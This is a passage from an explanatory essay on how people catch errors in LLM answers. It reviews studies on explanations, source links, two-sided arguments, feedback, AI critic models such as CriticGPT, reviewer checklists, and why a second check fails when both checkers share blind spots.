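A single explanation can increase the acceptance of wrong answers because it presents only one side. The researchers produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph of supporting detail. A reader who knows little about the subject can't tell which details are false or what the paragraph leaves out. Many readers may not examine the details at all. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In Kim's study, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of question answering with 136 participants,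 also suggests that the explanations people find helpful can make them less accurate when the AI is wrong.

Links to sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they saw links but didn't open any, and about 20% if there were no links. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links themselves may not account for the whole difference.

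The links in this experiment were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of LLM-based search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. Participants were more confident in their answers when links were present, even when Theta was wrong, so links can reassure people who never open them. Bad links could therefore make detection worse.

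Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which contradicted its claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants agreed with 70% of the contradictory answers and 83% of the consistent wrong ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways. Software could highlight contradictions, but they may become rarer, because Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's wrong arguments more consistent.

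Users can also ask a chatbot to reconsider. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or reasons the answer might be wrong. Participants changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Arguments for both sides

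If one-sided explanations mislead people, having the LLM argue both sides could help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Some participants read the model's verdict on each claim with an explanation. These verdicts were right for 78% of the claims in the full set. Others read the model's arguments for and against each claim, or passages from Wikipedia.

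In the table, "rejected" means that a participant's answer differed from ChatGPT's verdict, whether or not they had seen it. The d′ values are again calculated from the paper's figures.

| What participants read | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 49% | 39% | 0.25 |
| Verdict with an explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 0.76 |
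| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Passages and verdict with explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.95 |

Arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, as Si and colleagues report, but they don't seem to have made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants rejected more of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts but also more of its right ones, and d′ stayed almost the same. With only 16 people in each group, small differences in the table mean little. At these rates, ChatGPT would have to be right less than 60% of the time for people who read both sides to be more accurate than people who read one explanation.

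With a model that is right 78% of the time, two-sided arguments would still be worth using if accepting a wrong verdict did at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could easily be true of a drug dose, where rejecting a right answer may lead only to a phone call to a pharmacist.

Participants who read both arguments mostly compared how convincing they were. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 had failed to defend the side it was given. Readers probably can't rely on such failures with newer models, since GPT-5 never conceded when Jones and colleagues instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

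The Wikipedia passages were at least as useful as either kind of argument, but participants needed 2.5 minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for a single explanation. Participants who had both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation were no faster than those who had only the passages, and they rejected fewer wrong verdicts.

### Explanations combined with feedback

Explanations might be more useful to people who have a chance to learn when to believe them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 74 earlier studies. The studies compared people working with an AI, people alone and the AI alone on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. An earlier analysis of the same studies had found that people working with an AI did worse on average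 than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Berger and colleagues measured this difference in standard deviations. A positive value means that the combination beat both the person and the AI. They then compared studies where participants were told the correct answer after each case with studies where they weren't.

| Condition | Number of results | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
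|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Fairly strong evidence links explanations without feedback to worse joint performance. The evidence that explanations with feedback produce better performance than either partner alone is weak, because the interval includes zero. The two conditions differed by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

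Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that were easier to learn, which would produce the same pattern. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, the direction of the effects stayed the same. They say that only experiments that vary feedback can show whether it causes the improvement.

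People can improve their joint performance with an AI without getting better at detecting its errors, because they can learn to follow an AI that is usually right. This can lead them to accept its mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that feedback on an LLM's perfect record made students more likely to accept its first error.

### AI critics

Developers can help people detect errors by giving them a list of possible ones. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw critiques by a model trained to describe such flaws.

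*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that the location of each error was known. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals.

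Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. The paper shows the detection rates only in charts. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know the relevant software libraries.

Contractors reviewed code with naturally occurring errors that a person had already caught once. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. But CriticGPT raised many more trivial objections and reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its comments deleted some of the bad ones, so their reviews had fewer of these problems than CriticGPT's but more than those of contractors who worked alone.

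Part of a critic model's advantage comes from raising more objections. McAleese and colleagues found that critics were more likely to catch a given bug when they made more claims, and that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The results for teams of people and critics are better evidence of a real improvement, because the teams found about as many problems as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

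CriticGPT also found errors in answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem with such an answer, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of its reports on these answers didn't lead to a much lower rating.

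False reports of errors can lead people to make mistakes, as well as waste their time. McAleese and Trębacz, who announced CriticGPT for OpenAI, acknowledge that trainers sometimes made mistakes after it reported problems that did not exist. Readers who rely too much on an LLM's answers may also rely too much on criticism from an LLM.

OpenAI's later code reviewer makes fewer comments on purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted a slightly lower detection rate in exchange for more reliable comments. They want each comment to have a high value of

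chance it is right × loss avoided − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes a programmer five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. If each false alarm also makes the programmer less likely to read the next comment, and that wastes the equivalent of another 30 minutes, the comment needs at least a 42% chance of being right.

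The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the newer reviewer's comments on code written by people and 46% of its comments on code generated by Codex, OpenAI's programming system. These percentages are only a rough measure of usefulness, since a programmer can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. They come from OpenAI's own account, which includes no detection rate for programmers with and without the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will take a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

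### Checklists for models and people

A model may find more errors if somebody tells it where to look. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference and tested two LLMs as peer reviewers. Each error contradicted something else in the manuscript, so a reviewer could find it without outside knowledge. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times faster when the results showed it was 2.25 times faster.

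The models first got an ordinary request for a review. A second version added instructions to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, and descriptions of figures with the figures.

| Model and material | Errors detected, ordinary request | Errors detected, told to cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
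| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Overall, the instruction raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. That is a large improvement for one instruction, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. Alharbi gives no false alarm rate, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the models flagging more problems, whether real or not. False alarms are a real possibility, since half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received.

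Even the better rates are below the roughly 30% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers caught, although no person searched for these 145 errors. Both models are also older, open-weight models, and the leading models of 2026 would presumably do better. Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage over Qwen, because it also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them. A person who rechecked 63 of those judgments agreed with 92% of them.

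The added instruction is essentially a checklist, which is also commonly used to reduce human error. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which using measures like this at the moment of decision worked better than teaching clinicians about bias in advance. At the *BMJ*, training reviewers in advance had only a small effect.

But a checklist works only if people complete it, and the staff in the opioid simulation mostly didn't. It also covers only the errors that its author thought of. For example, a reviewer who compares every number in an abstract with the tables can still miss that the study had no control group.

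### Why a second check can fail

An independent second reader can catch errors that nobody thought to put on a checklist. The second reader adds less when both readers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose a report contains 100 errors, of which 60 are visible on the page and 40 are in the reasoning. The first reader catches 90% of the visible errors and 15% of the reasoning errors, or 54 + 6 = 60 in total. The table compares three possible second readers.

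| Second reader | Catches alone | Caught by at least one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, with misses unrelated to the first reader's | 60 | 84 |
| Equally good, with the same weakness in reasoning | 60 | 70.5 |
| Worse, but catches 40% of both kinds | 40 | 76 |

Suppose a text contains 100 errors and each of two readers misses 40 of them. If their misses are unrelated, about 16 errors get past both readers, so the second reader adds 24 to what the first one caught. But the readers may share a weakness. If each misses 10% of the 60 visible errors and 85% of the 40 errors in reasoning, about 29.5 get past both, and the second reader adds only 10.5. A less accurate reader without that weakness, who catches 40% of the errors the first reader missed, adds 16. So it can be better to choose a second reader who thinks differently than one who is more accurate overall.

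For two equally good readers who each miss a share m of the errors,

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 in the first row of the table and about 0.56 in the second. If r is 1, the second reader finds nothing new.

A second reader also adds false alarms, which somebody then has to sort from the real errors. If each reader wrongly flags 20% of correct statements and these mistakes are unrelated, the two together flag 36%. One reader alone has a d′ of 1.1. A pair whose misses are unrelated has a d′ of 1.4, but a pair that tends to miss the same errors has only 0.9. The second pair catches more errors than one reader but is worse at separating wrong statements from correct ones.

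People often share blind spots because they have the same training or because one hears the other's conclusion first, as can happen when nurses double-check each other's work. LLMs may share even more. With the ordinary request, neither of the models Alharbi tested caught any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" where the tables showed an improvement, so using both would not have helped. Pixtral-Large caught 36% of numerical contradictions in the text and Qwen caught 1%, so adding Qwen to Pixtral-Large would have helped very little, but adding Pixtral-Large to Qwen would have helped a lot.

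A model may be especially unreliable at checking its own work. OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model, and the reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in code by people than in code by Codex. The reviewer may miss the kinds of errors the generator makes, although the two sets of bugs may also have differed in difficulty. In another test by McAleese and colleagues, critics didn't significantly help contractors tell a correct solution to a hard programming problem from an incorrect one. ChatGPT could solve these problems only after many attempts, and the critics couldn't spot the errors in the failed attempts.

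A person probably complements an LLM better than a second LLM of similar ability does. In the puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, the models' success rates were more closely related to each other's than to people's. But the person has to do some independent reading. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments often kept or deleted them, and less often added their own. If they had read the code before opening the comments, they might have found more of what the critic missed, though this would have taken longer. Running a program or looking up a court decision is a different kind of check, because the result doesn't depend on whether the text seemed convincing to the person or the LLM.
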